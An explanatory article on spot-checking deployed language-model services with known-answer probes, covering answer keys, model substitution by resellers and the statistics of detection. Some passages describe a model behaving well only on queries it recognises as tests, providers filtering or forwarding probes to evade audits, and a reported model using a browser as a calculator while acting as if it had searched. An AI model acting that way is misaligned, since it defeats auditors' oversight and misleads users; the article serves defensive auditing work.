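# Spot-checking deployed language models with known-answer queries

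## What is a known-answer spot check?

A known-answer spot check tests a language model that is already in use. Among ordinary users' requests, the tester sends the model a query whose correct answer they already know, then compares the reply with that answer.

Most people and companies that use a large language model send text to a provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sends text back. The provider may have developed the model or may only host or resell it. Either way, the customer pays for a named model but cannot see which model wrote a given reply or whether the system was working properly at the time.

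A probe is a query with a known answer, sent to check the service. A real request is a query from an ordinary user, and the service's production traffic is all of its real requests together. The auditor is whoever sends the probes, and may be a regulator, an academic researcher, a customer checking a purchase, or a developer checking its own product.

### The answer key

The auditor compares the model's reply with an answer key. The simplest key is an exact answer. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) build such keys from obscure numerical facts. They ask the genuine model each question several times under slightly different settings, and they keep the question and store the answer only if the model gives the same figure every time. The stored figure may be wrong, in which case a factually correct reply counts as a failure. A model's consistent error about a little-known fact helps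 to identify it, because other models will often give a different number.

Other probes have no single correct wording but do have a required behaviour. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, checks the outside companies that host them. One check in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* covers tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to make other software do something, such as run a search. According to the documentation of EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of that check, the auditor sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service, looking at whether the model called a tool in the same places and what the calls contained.

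For queries with no right answer, the key is the known distribution of a reference model's replies. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each overuses different symbols and runs. One reply carries little information, so the auditor collects a batch and compares its pattern with one collected beforehand from the genuine model. With this kind of key, almost any prompt can serve as a probe. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses ordinary user conversations, code and mathematics prompts. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model locally and computes how unlikely each returned text would be if that model had written it.

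### Where faults come from

The software and hardware that serve a trained model to its users sometimes fail. In 2025, for example, several serving faults at Anthropic degraded the replies of its Claude models. Accidental faults like these affect a probe as often as a real request of the same type, so the auditor could label every probe openly, provided that the labelled probes pass through the same machines as real requests. The probes do need to vary, because a bug that corrupts only long replies will not show up on short ones. Moonshot includes a set of long mathematics problems in its checks because they expose bugs in the cache of intermediate results, and damage from quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory), that short tests miss.

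Checking a provider that cheats requires a different design. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), a study of companies that sell access to many models through one interface, warns that a gateway may route requests to a cheaper model, cut prompts or replies short, or bill for text it never processed, all without customers seeing it. Serving a different model from the one advertised is called substitution, or partial substitution if the provider does it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* points out that no single reply can reveal partial substitution. A cheating provider also has good reason to look for auditors. Fang and colleagues warn that a reseller can filter out recognisable probes or forward them to the genuine model, and they consider the possibility that it routes requests according to their content, the user's account or the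 time of day. Probes therefore have to read like ordinary requests and come from ordinary-looking accounts, and the auditor must be able to replace any that are no longer usable.

The provider may also be running the model it advertises, but with the model itself behaving well on queries it identifies as tests and differently on the rest. This depends on test awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The model normally sees only the query's text and any files or tools that come with it, not billing records or account history, so the auditor has to disguise the test through its content. The auditor also cannot use the genuine model's answers as the answer key, because the reference copy would misbehave in the same way. The key has to be behaviour that people have independently judged to be right.

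A failed probe does not show which of these caused the failure. A cheaper model may be answering because of a configuration mistake or because somebody wanted to save money, and the replies look the same in either case.

### Who can send probes, and what they can see

A customer sees the least, with access only to the returned text, the bill and the delay. That is enough for all three kinds of key, as long as the customer can also query a trustworthy copy of the model, either through the developer's own service or by running it locally if the developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Academic researchers mostly work from the same position, though they can buy from many providers and compare them.

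Some verification methods need more access, such as a record of the model's internal activations or trusted monitoring software on the provider's machines. Customers of a hosted service do not have that access, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes. Other methods rely on the provider to report honestly which model it ran. A developer checking its own service, by contrast, can read logs, trace a failed probe to a particular machine, and insert probes where they show no sign of coming from a separate account. A developer checking outside hosts, as Moonshot does, has the best possible reference for the answer key but can test the host only from outside. A regulator can buy access like any customer, and any further access depends on what the law lets it demand.

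### How it differs from other tests

Developers test a model heavily before they release it, but those tests cannot reveal a bug introduced by a later software update or a reseller that swaps the model afterwards. Monitoring a deployed system is a separate task, and a less settled one. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), reported on it after three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it. One reason NIST gives for such monitoring is that AI systems vary and behave unpredictably.

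Another way to monitor a deployed model is to grade a sample of real conversations. This has a great advantage over probing because there is no test for the service to recognise. But nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a person or another model has to judge each reply, and either can make mistakes. The auditor also needs access to users' conversations, which almost nobody except the provider has. Probes are easy to grade, often automatically, but they show only how the service treats probes, and the auditor has to justify applying the results to production traffic.

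### Where the idea comes from

A known-answer spot check uses the same arithmetic as discovery sampling, in which an auditor looks for something rare and serious, typically fraud, and wants to be fairly sure of finding at least one case if the rate is high enough to matter. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a handbook from the audit agency of the US Congress, gives an example with a population of 500 items. The evaluators decide that an error rate of 1 percent, or five bad items, would be intolerable. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, they need a random sample of 225. They can stop at the first error, and if they find none in the whole sample, they conclude that the rate is below 1 percent. In discovery sampling, though, the auditor plants nothing, and instead draws genuine records and works out afterwards what each should have contained.

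The practice of planting known answers comes from distributed computing. Around 2000, projects that needed huge amounts of computing had begun to send work over the internet to strangers' machines. Where participants were paid, some could claim money for work they had skipped. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed that the supervisor work out a few results in advance and require each participant to find them in the course of the job. A participant who skips part of the work risks missing one. The simpler version of the scheme aimed to make cheating unprofitable.

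Companies that pay people online for small tasks such as labelling images use the same method and call the checks gold questions. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes it as a common approach that is attractive because a computer can mark the answers. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can pool what they know to identify the gold questions, then take care only over those. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets two conditions for a good gold question. Its answer must be certain, because an ambiguous question doesn't distinguish careful workers from careless ones, and it must match the other items in format and distribution. Both conditions apply to language models almost unchanged.

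### Evidence from unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell. (An API is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.) They first examined the code published with papers at two 2024 research conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model over an API, 21 used at least one of these resellers. They then traced the resellers' addresses through other public code and found 17 services that appeared in 187 research papers.

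They then audited three of the more popular resellers, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). To identify each model, they used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of queries to an endpoint and finds the known model with the most similar replies. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 percent) were identified as a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but were unusually far from the official version. Two of the resellers sold a model as OpenAI's GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official GPT-5 price.

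Error in the tool does not explain the eleven failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not, it wrongly flagged honest service 3 percent of the time and missed substitution 5 percent of the time. At a 3 percent rate of false alarms, 24 honest endpoints would have produced about one failure. In four of the eleven, however, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, so the label was false but this was hardly the classic fraud of substituting a weaker model. The count may also be too low, because the queries in LLMmap are fixed and a reseller that knew them could have sent them to the real model. The three resellers were picked for their popularity, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the market and no evidence about official services. Fang and colleagues, using a different method and a wider spread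 of sellers, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms.

An endpoint can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82 percent on the official service to about 37 percent. One question described a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks for a transfer to another hospital. The official service answered it correctly in all three runs, while every reseller gave the same wrong answer in all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Resellers also change suppliers without notice, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who must use one to keep mixing in a few probes, daily or every few thousand requests.

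### The quantities, in one example

A service that handles one million requests a day and gives a faulty reply to one in every thousand produces a thousand bad replies a day, but a customer who tries a few dozen queries will very probably see nothing wrong. The misbehaviour rate, p, is the share of requests on which the fault is active, which in this example is 0.001.

Even when the fault is active, the service may pass a probe, since a cheaper model still gets many answers right. Sensitivity, q, is the chance that the service fails a probe on which the fault is active. When Fang and colleagues asked other models the questions stored for one model, those models matched the stored answer 44 to 79 percent of the time, so q for one question was roughly 0.2 to 0.55. If q is 0.5 in the example, the fault causes a failure on only one probe in 2,000.

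The background failure rate, a, is the chance that a faithful model fails a probe. For the same questions, it was about 0.07 to 0.16, because the genuine models did not always give the same answer. Honest providers also raise this rate by choosing their own settings, usually undocumented, for how randomly the model picks its words or how strongly it avoids repetition. *API-TAIL* could clear one developer's own endpoint only after allowing for such a repetition setting.

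Last comes the recognition rate, r, the share of probes that the checked party identifies as tests. For an accident it is zero. If a cheat treats every recognised probe faithfully, the chance that any one probe fails is

(1 − r)pq + [1 − (1 − r)p]a

If p is 0.001, q and r are both 0.5, and a is 0.01, the faulty service fails about 102 of every 10,000 probes, compared with 100 for a healthy service.

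An audit consists of a number of probes, n, and a rule for when to raise an alarm. Its detection probability, which statisticians call power, is the chance that it raises an alarm when the fault is present. Its false alarm probability is the chance that it raises an alarm when the service has no fault. The smallest possible audit in the example uses one probe and raises an alarm if the service fails it. With a perfect key and no recognition (q = 1, a = 0, r = 0), this audit has a detection probability of one in a thousand and never raises a false alarm. If a rises to 0.01, its false alarm probability becomes one in a hundred.

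## How many probes does it take to catch a rare fault once?

An auditor needs to send many probes to have a good chance of catching a rare fault. The number is easiest to work out if a healthy model never fails a probe (a = 0), because one failure then proves that something is wrong. The auditor only needs enough probes to make at least one failure likely.

### The detection formula

With no background failures, a probe fails with probability pq, the misbehaviour rate times the sensitivity, and passes with probability 1 − pq. If the probes are independent of one another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − pq)^n. The detection probability is therefore

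1 − (1 − pq)^n

An auditor who wants a detection probability of c (the confidence level, usually 95 percent) sets (1 − pq)^n equal to 1 − c and takes logarithms, which gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − pq)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Misbehaviour rate (p) | Sensitivity (q) | Probes for 90% | Probes for 95% | Probes for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 1 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
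| 0.1% | 1 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 4,605 | 5,990 | 9,209 |
| 0.0352% | 1 | 6,541 | 8,510 | 13,081 |

The rate in the last row comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An auditor whose probes were a fair sample of ordinary traffic would need about 8,500 of them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. An auditor who sent only arithmetic questions would presumably need far fewer, because p is the fault's rate on the requests the auditor sends.

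For 95 percent confidence, n is about 3/(pq), because the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.9957 and ln(1 − pq) is almost exactly −pq for small values. This means the auditor sends enough probes to expect three failures. Sending only enough to expect one failure is too few, since 1,000 probes miss a one-in-a-thousand fault 37 percent of the time. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) rounds up to a "Rule of Five".

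Raising confidence takes fewer extra probes than catching a rarer fault. Doubling the number of probes cuts the chance of a miss from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but a fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many probes to catch with the same confidence. A weaker answer key also requires more probes, because halving q doubles n.

### Why the volume of traffic hardly matters

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the service, so an auditor needs the same 2,995 probes whether the service handles ten thousand requests a day or a hundred million. Rivest compares this to sampling well-mixed sand in which a small fraction of the grains are black. A handful will probably contain a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

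Size does have a small effect when the auditor draws from a fixed pile and never draws the same item twice. Election audits work like this. Officials pick some precincts at random and count their paper ballots by hand to check the electronic totals. Each good precinct they set aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be bad. If b of the N precincts are bad and officials count n, the chance that they miss every bad one is

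(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − b + 1))

To see why, imagine that the n counted precincts are already chosen and the bad ones fall among the N places one at a time. Each factor is the chance that the next bad precinct falls outside the counted ones.

Finding the right n from this product takes a computer and some trial and error. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, wanted something that election officials could work out on a pocket calculator. In effect, their solution replaces the different denominators with their average, N − (b − 1)/2. This can only overstate the chance of a miss, and it makes all b factors equal, so the equation solves directly:

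n = (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

again rounded up. They proved that the answer is never too small, and that it is at most three too large for any confidence level up to 99.75 percent.

If 1 percent of the items are bad, the formula gives 225 draws from a population of 500 for 95 percent confidence, which is the figure in GAO's example. It gives 258 from 1,000, 294 from 10,000 and 299 from a million, the last of which matches the simple formula. For a service with a million requests and a thousand faulty replies a day, it gives 2,990 draws, compared with 2,995 from the simple formula.

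Even that tiny saving may not apply to probes. Election officials draw from a fixed set of precincts, but each probe adds a new request. If each request independently has a chance p of going wrong, the simple formula is exact at any volume. The election formula suits an auditor who grades real conversations from a log, or a provider that diverts a fixed number of each day's requests, counting probes among them.

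Rules that set the sample as a percentage of the total therefore make little sense. Some US states have such rules, and California's required a 1 percent sample when Aslam and colleagues wrote. They point out that a 1 percent sample gives 95 percent confidence only if the total contains at least about 300 bad items. For a model service with a million requests a day, the rule would require 10,000 probes, over three times the number needed to catch a one-in-a-thousand fault with 95 percent confidence. For a service with 5,000 requests a day, it would require 50 probes, which would have about a 5 percent chance of catching the same fault.

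Traffic volume matters if the fault affects a fixed number of requests rather than a fixed share of them. Ten bad replies a day is one in 1,000 at a service with 10,000 daily requests and one in 100,000 at a service with a million. The busier service therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many probes to catch the fault once.

The auditor still has to decide how rare a fault is worth catching. In an election, the margin of victory can settle this. Suppose the winner led by 1 percent in a county of 400 precincts, and a cheat would not risk changing more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct. Reversing the outcome would then require tampering with at least ten precincts, and officials would need to count 103 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of them. Language models have no comparable margin from which to set p. A fault rate that is tolerable in a recipe service could be far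 too high in one that checks drug doses.

### The same calculation in accounting and food inspection

Accountants use this calculation in discovery sampling, and GAO's tables for it come from a 1966 handbook for US Air Force auditors. GAO notes that the method does not usually produce an estimate of the error rate, and that the work ends sooner when errors are more common than feared. The same is true of probing. If an auditor plans 2,995 probes to catch a one-in-a-thousand fault, but the fault actually occurs once in a hundred probes, the first failure will appear after about 100 probes on average.

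*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US listed companies, includes an example with the same arithmetic. An auditor is checking whether staff follow a required procedure and can tolerate lapses in up to 5 percent of cases. If a sample of 60 items contains no lapses, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low. The table above gives a similar number, 59 probes, for a 5 percent fault rate. Under the standard, population size has "virtually no effect" on the required sample size unless the population is very small.

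US food inspectors work from a table too. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, from the federal Food Safety and Inspection Service, derives the formula in five lines and lists 59 samples for a violation rate of 5 percent, 300 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. It also shows what a fixed budget can achieve. About 800 samples give a 90 percent chance of finding a violation that affects 0.29 percent of the product, a 95 percent chance at 0.37 percent and a 99 percent chance at 0.57 percent. An auditor who can afford 800 probes can read off the same figures, or find the smallest detectable rate for any budget by turning the formula round:

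p = [1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)] / q

Clients often object to sample sizes like 300 because they exceed the budget or seem excessive, according to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. More inspection can also cause political problems because it signals distrust. The report proposes using what the auditor already knows about the inventory, which the standard calculation ignores.

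### What a clean record shows

If the auditor sends all n probes and every one passes, the fault rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would have made this result unlikely. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a rule for the same problem in surgery. After n cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the complication rate is 3/n, provided n is above 30. This "rule of three" is the sample-size shortcut solved for the rate instead of n.

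For probes, the limit applies to pq, the rate at which they fail. After 3,000 probes with no failures, that limit is 0.1 percent. The limit on p is also 0.1 percent if q is 1, but it rises to 0.2 percent if q is 0.5, and there is no limit on p at all if the auditor has no idea what q is. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long, before relying on a report that nobody was harmed.

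The limit is also looser if one sighting is not enough. Williams and colleagues searched roughly 700,000 sampled replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and assumed they would reliably notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds, so they kept the chance of missing any particular one to 0.5 percent. Under those conditions, the smallest rate they could detect was 0.00286 percent, or about 20 expected appearances instead of three.

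The 95 percent in the rule of three describes the method, not the chance that this particular service's failure rate is below the limit. If the true failure rate were 3/n, a clean run would happen only about 5 percent of the time. Finding the chance that the service is below the limit requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how likely the auditor thought each possible rate was beforehand) and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the Bayesian limit is about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as 3/n. In a textbook example from *Planning*, a chapter on audit sampling, an auditor who wants to rule out an error rate of 3 percent needs 99 clean items by the standard method and 98 by the Bayesian one.

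*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that this agreement depends heavily on the prior. Another standard prior meant to express ignorance gives a limit of about 1.9/n, and others give limits as close to zero as one likes. All of these priors are unrealistic because they put half the probability on rates above 50 percent. Winkler and colleagues prefer priors based on real information. In their example, none of the 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused one in about 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three puts the limit for the new agent at 1.8 percent, twelve times the old rate, which hardly anyone would believe. With a prior that expects the new agent to resemble the old one, the limit is 0.11 percent.

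An auditor of a language model often has information of this sort, though it may take a different form. A reseller is probably either honest, with a rate of zero, or cheating often enough to make money. Suppose the auditor thinks a reseller is equally likely to be honest or to substitute a cheaper model on 1 percent of requests, and that the cheaper model would fail every probe it received. After 299 passed probes, the probability of cheating falls from 50 percent to just under 5 percent. If the suspected rate is one in 10,000, the same 299 probes lower it only to 49 percent.

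Clean results are weak evidence about very rare events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how well a 520-trial benchmark can distinguish a model that does harm at some rate from one that does harm half as often. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, a clean benchmark multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 1.3. At one in 100,000, it multiplies them by 1.003, while a single harmful output would nearly double the odds in favour of the more harmful model. Williams and colleagues warn that even a million simulated conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. By the detection formula, the chance of seeing it is about 10 percent.

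### Faults that the probes cannot trigger

Suppose a software update garbles every reply in Japanese and all of the probes are in English. The fault's rate on the probes is zero, so the detection probability is zero for every n. Ten thousand probes could come back clean while the service failed every user who writes in Japanese. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the fault rate, but that limit would apply only to requests like the probes.

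Accountants count this as "nonsampling risk", the risk of error that remains however large the sample is. An auditor can write to every customer whose debt appears in a company's books and still miss a debt that the books leave out. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should draw the sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents, which can reveal unrecorded sales. The equivalent for a model service is to start from the kinds of requests users send and check that each kind has probes.

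Auditors who can test on real requests can also calculate an upper limit on the combined probability of all the types of failure they have not yet found, using the method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). The paper's simulations repeatedly draw 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961. The method works because every session in the collection, and so every type of failure in it, has a chance of being drawn. Known-answer probes don't give every type of failure that chance, because auditors choose them partly for being easy to mark. Many real requests have no clear right answer, and the probes would miss a fault confined to those requests.

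### What the formula assumes

The sample sizes in the table are usually too small for a real audit, because services break the formula's assumptions in several ways.

The formula assumes that the probes are independent, so the choice of questions matters. Suppose a cheaper model always fails half of the questions in the auditor's pool and always passes the rest, so that q averages 0.5. If the auditor picks a question at random for each probe, 5,990 probes give the 95 percent chance of detection in the table. If the auditor instead picks one question and sends it 5,990 times, there is about an even chance that the cheaper model always passes it, in which case the auditor will never detect the fault. Faults that come in bursts also break independence.

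The formula also assumes that the rate p stays constant, so a clean record from last month gives no assurance about an update the provider installed this morning. It assumes, too, that nobody recognises the probes. If a cheating provider spots half of them, the auditor needs twice as many, and if it spots them all, the auditor can't detect the fault.

The assumption that a healthy model never fails is the hardest to verify, because the evidence for it is itself a record without failures. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when the daughter of one of them tested positive on a newborn blood test that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The rule of three put the upper limit on the false positive rate at 0.023 percent, from which they calculated a 1.8 percent chance that the child had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000,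 gave a 5.3 percent chance, so using the cautious upper limit had made a real warning look less serious.

An auditor who sent 13,000 probes to a trusted copy of a model and saw no failures would get the same two figures for a. If a is one in 14,000, a healthy service would fail at least one of 2,995 probes about 19 percent of the time. If a is at the upper limit, it would do so about half the time.

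## What if a faithful model sometimes fails the probe?

A language model's replies vary, so even a healthy service will fail some probes. The auditor has to count failures and raise an alarm only when there are more than a healthy service would plausibly produce. This takes more probes, often many times more, than raising an alarm at the first failure.

### Counting failures against a threshold

If nobody recognises the probes, a service with misbehaviour rate p, sensitivity q and background failure rate a fails them at an overall rate of

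f = (1 − p)a + pq

A healthy service fails at rate a, so the gap between the two is p(q − a).

The auditor can use a binomial test to choose the threshold. If a healthy service receives n independent probes, the chance that it fails at least k of them is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j probes out of n. The auditor picks the smallest k that brings this chance down to 5 percent or less. Putting f in place of a then gives the detection probability.

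Suppose p is 1 percent, q is 1 and a is 2 percent. The faulty service then fails 2.98 percent of probes and the healthy one fails 2 percent. Out of 2,700 probes, the auditor expects 54 failures from a healthy service and about 80 from the faulty one. If the auditor raises an alarm at 67 failures, the probability of a false alarm is just under 5 percent and the probability of catching the fault is about 95 percent. If a were zero, the auditor could send only 299 probes and raise an alarm at the first failure. With a at 2 percent, that rule would raise a false alarm on a healthy service 99.8 percent of the time.

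For 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection, a good approximation is

n = [1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 1.645 × √(f(1 − f))]² / (f − a)²

The number 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 percent of the time. The normal approximation is poor when the auditor expects only a few failures, so the smaller entries below come from the exact binomial formula. The larger entries are rounded.

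| Background failure rate (a) | Probes if p = 10% | Probes if p = 1% | Probes if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 29 | 570 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 56 | 1,600 | 115,000 |
| 2% | 64 | 2,700 | 226,000 |

### Why rare faults become so expensive

With a background failure rate a of 2 percent, detecting a 0.1 percent fault takes 84 times as many probes as detecting a 1 percent fault, compared with ten times as many when a is zero. The extra failures from the fault grow in proportion to the number of probes n, but they have to stand out from the random variation in background failures, which grows as the square root of n. When the fault rate p is small compared with a, the number of probes needed therefore grows as 1/p² instead of 1/p.

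In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues worked out which pattern applies to partial substitution. Their random-digit audit, IRIS, scores how untypical each reply is of the advertised model and counts any score above a threshold as a failure. Sometimes the threshold can be set so that the substitute's replies cross it fairly often and the advertised model's replies almost never do, which makes a far smaller than p. The auditor can then raise an alarm at the first failure and needs about 3/(pq) queries for 95 percent detection, as if there were no background failures, so the number of queries grows as 1/p.

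If the substitute produces much the same strings as the honest model, no threshold separates them this well, and the number of queries needed grows as 1/p². Zhang and colleagues prove that when the two models are similar enough, no other test on the same replies can do better.

The 1/p pattern, which needs fewer queries, is fairly common because one model may often produce a string that another almost never does. In pools of 17 and 45 models, 62 to 85 percent of the pairs that differed enough to test fitted this pattern. The pattern that needs more queries appeared when Zhang and colleagues compared a model with itself at a slightly different temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks words). They could not reach 95 percent detection within 256 queries, however large the share of altered replies.

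### What IRIS achieved on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues collected replies from 17 commercial and open models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. They then simulated a cheating provider by mixing one model's replies into another's. Their paper reports two sets of results for these mixtures, and each set measures something different.

| Share of requests substituted | Queries to rank the cheat as more suspicious 95% of the time | Detection probability of the 80-query audit |
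|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 64 | 11% |
| 10% | about 32 | 30% |
| 20% | about 16 | 67% |
| 30% | not reported | 85% |
| 40% | about 8 | not reported |
| 50% | not reported | 96% |

The ranking figures come from a diagnostic in which the tester has one batch of replies from an honest service and one from a cheating service. Each figure is the batch size at which the cheating batch looks more suspicious 95 percent of the time, for the median pair of models. Halving the substituted share doubles the required batch size, as the 1/p pattern predicts. But a real auditor has only the suspect's batch and must decide whether it is suspicious enough to justify an accusation. Ranking two batches doesn't involve that decision, so it has no false alarm rate.

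The 80-query audit does make that decision. Although 32 queries were enough for the ranking, the audit catches a 10 percent substitution less than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold so that about 5 percent of honest replies would cross it, which puts the audit in the 1/p² pattern. The audit's false alarm rate averaged 1.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 54 of the 272 possible model pairs from these detection figures beforehand because the replies were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and a provider looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a close relative.

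### Measuring the background rate

An auditor who wants to raise an alarm at the first failure has to show that a, the chance that the genuine model fails a probe, is tiny. With 50 probes and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, a can be no more than 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, establishing this takes 3,000 replies from the genuine model without a failure. Zhang and colleagues reach the same figure, and calculate that 1,000 clean replies would support an audit of only 16 queries, while 10,000 would support one of 166. Raising an alarm at the first failure therefore reduces the number of queries to the suspect model but requires thousands to the genuine one. An auditor who checks many providers of the same model can reuse the genuine model's replies.

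Small reference samples caused bad errors in the 80-query audit. For 22 pairs of models, the sample of honest replies happened to contain no failures, so the test treated a as zero. In the worst case, the test raised a false alarm 56 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the measured rate with an upper confidence limit and used an exact binomial test. This lowered the worst false alarm rate to 39 percent but cut detection of a 30 percent substitution from 85 to 78 percent.

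The same problem affects the choice of n. In another test, Zhang and colleagues estimated a and q from about 33 replies per model and calculated how many queries would detect a 30 percent substitution 90 percent of the time. The resulting audits detected it 73 percent of the time on average, and fewer than a fifth of the pairs reached 90 percent.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

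KBF, the audit that Fang and colleagues published in May 2026, has to allow for the genuine model sometimes giving a different answer from the one stored. After choosing the questions, Fang and colleagues send them to the genuine model again and measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones. They use a 99 percent upper confidence limit on this rate as *a*, then apply the binomial test to the suspect service.

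For Claude Opus 4.6, the genuine model changed its answer to 4.3 percent of 681 questions. The upper limit is then about 6.4 percent, and the mismatch rate must reach about 8 percent to raise an alarm. Three resellers of this model had mismatch rates of 8.2, 9.0 and 47.9 percent. All three fail the audit, but the evidence against the first two is far weaker.

In tests on 16 commercial models, Fang and colleagues tried all 155 full substitutions by a model from the same price tier or a cheaper one, and caught every one. Retests of the 16 genuine models produced no false alarms, and neither did 28 more retests in September 2026 with new questions. By the rule of three, 44 clean retests are still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 7 percent.

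Full substitution is easy to detect because p is 1, so the failure rate rises from a few percent to q. For partial substitution, Fang and colleagues ran simulations with stored replies. Each request carried up to ten questions and went entirely to one model, so its answers were not independent. The team therefore treated each request as one observation and compared its mismatch rate with the genuine model's rate on the same questions, which also controls for question difficulty.

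With two rounds of questions, the audit detected substitution 95 percent of the time once a budget model handled 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute in the same class as the advertised model had to handle 22 to 55 percent. With one round, the ranges were 22 to 50 percent for a budget model and 34 to 75 percent for a model in the same class. A provider could therefore send a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model and probably pass.

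### Comparing whole distributions

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin presented in 2025, needs no right answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect and a reference, several times each. For any two replies to a prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If the two services run the same model, replies from different services should agree about as often as replies from the same service. The test statistic is

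(average agreement within the suspect's replies) + (average agreement within the reference's replies) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

To set the threshold, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels that show which service each reply came from and recalculates the statistic. The alarm goes off if the statistic with the real labels is larger than 95 percent of the values with shuffled labels.

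In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this method against a provider that substitutes at random. They mixed replies from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from copies quantised to 8 bits. When the quantised copy wrote 20 percent of the replies, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, which is its false alarm rate, so it did no better than chance. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20 percent of the time even when the quantised copy wrote every reply.

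A quantised copy is about the hardest substitute to detect, because it is nearly the same model. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell quantised versions of several models from the originals, using 10,000 replies from each version, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Some auditors will not want to detect quantisation anyway. Fang and colleagues count it as ordinary variation between providers, and their audit passed all nine quantised services they tried.

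Model equality testing is much better at detecting a different model, but it reacts to harmless differences in settings. Fang and colleagues tested it on services with various temperatures, role instructions and retrieved documents. It caught all 60 full substitutions but flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. IRIS caught 48 of the 60 substitutions and flagged the genuine model in 6 of the 30 trials, while KBF made no errors. Fang and colleagues designed KBF and adapted the rival methods to this task, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The false alarms are still a serious concern, because an auditor rarely knows which settings a provider uses.

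### Counting improbable replies

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) deals with unknown settings by building them into the threshold. Using a local copy of the advertised model, the auditor calculates the surprisal of each token in a returned text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The model's own probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at each position, and its variance. The score for a whole reply is

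z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / √(total variance)

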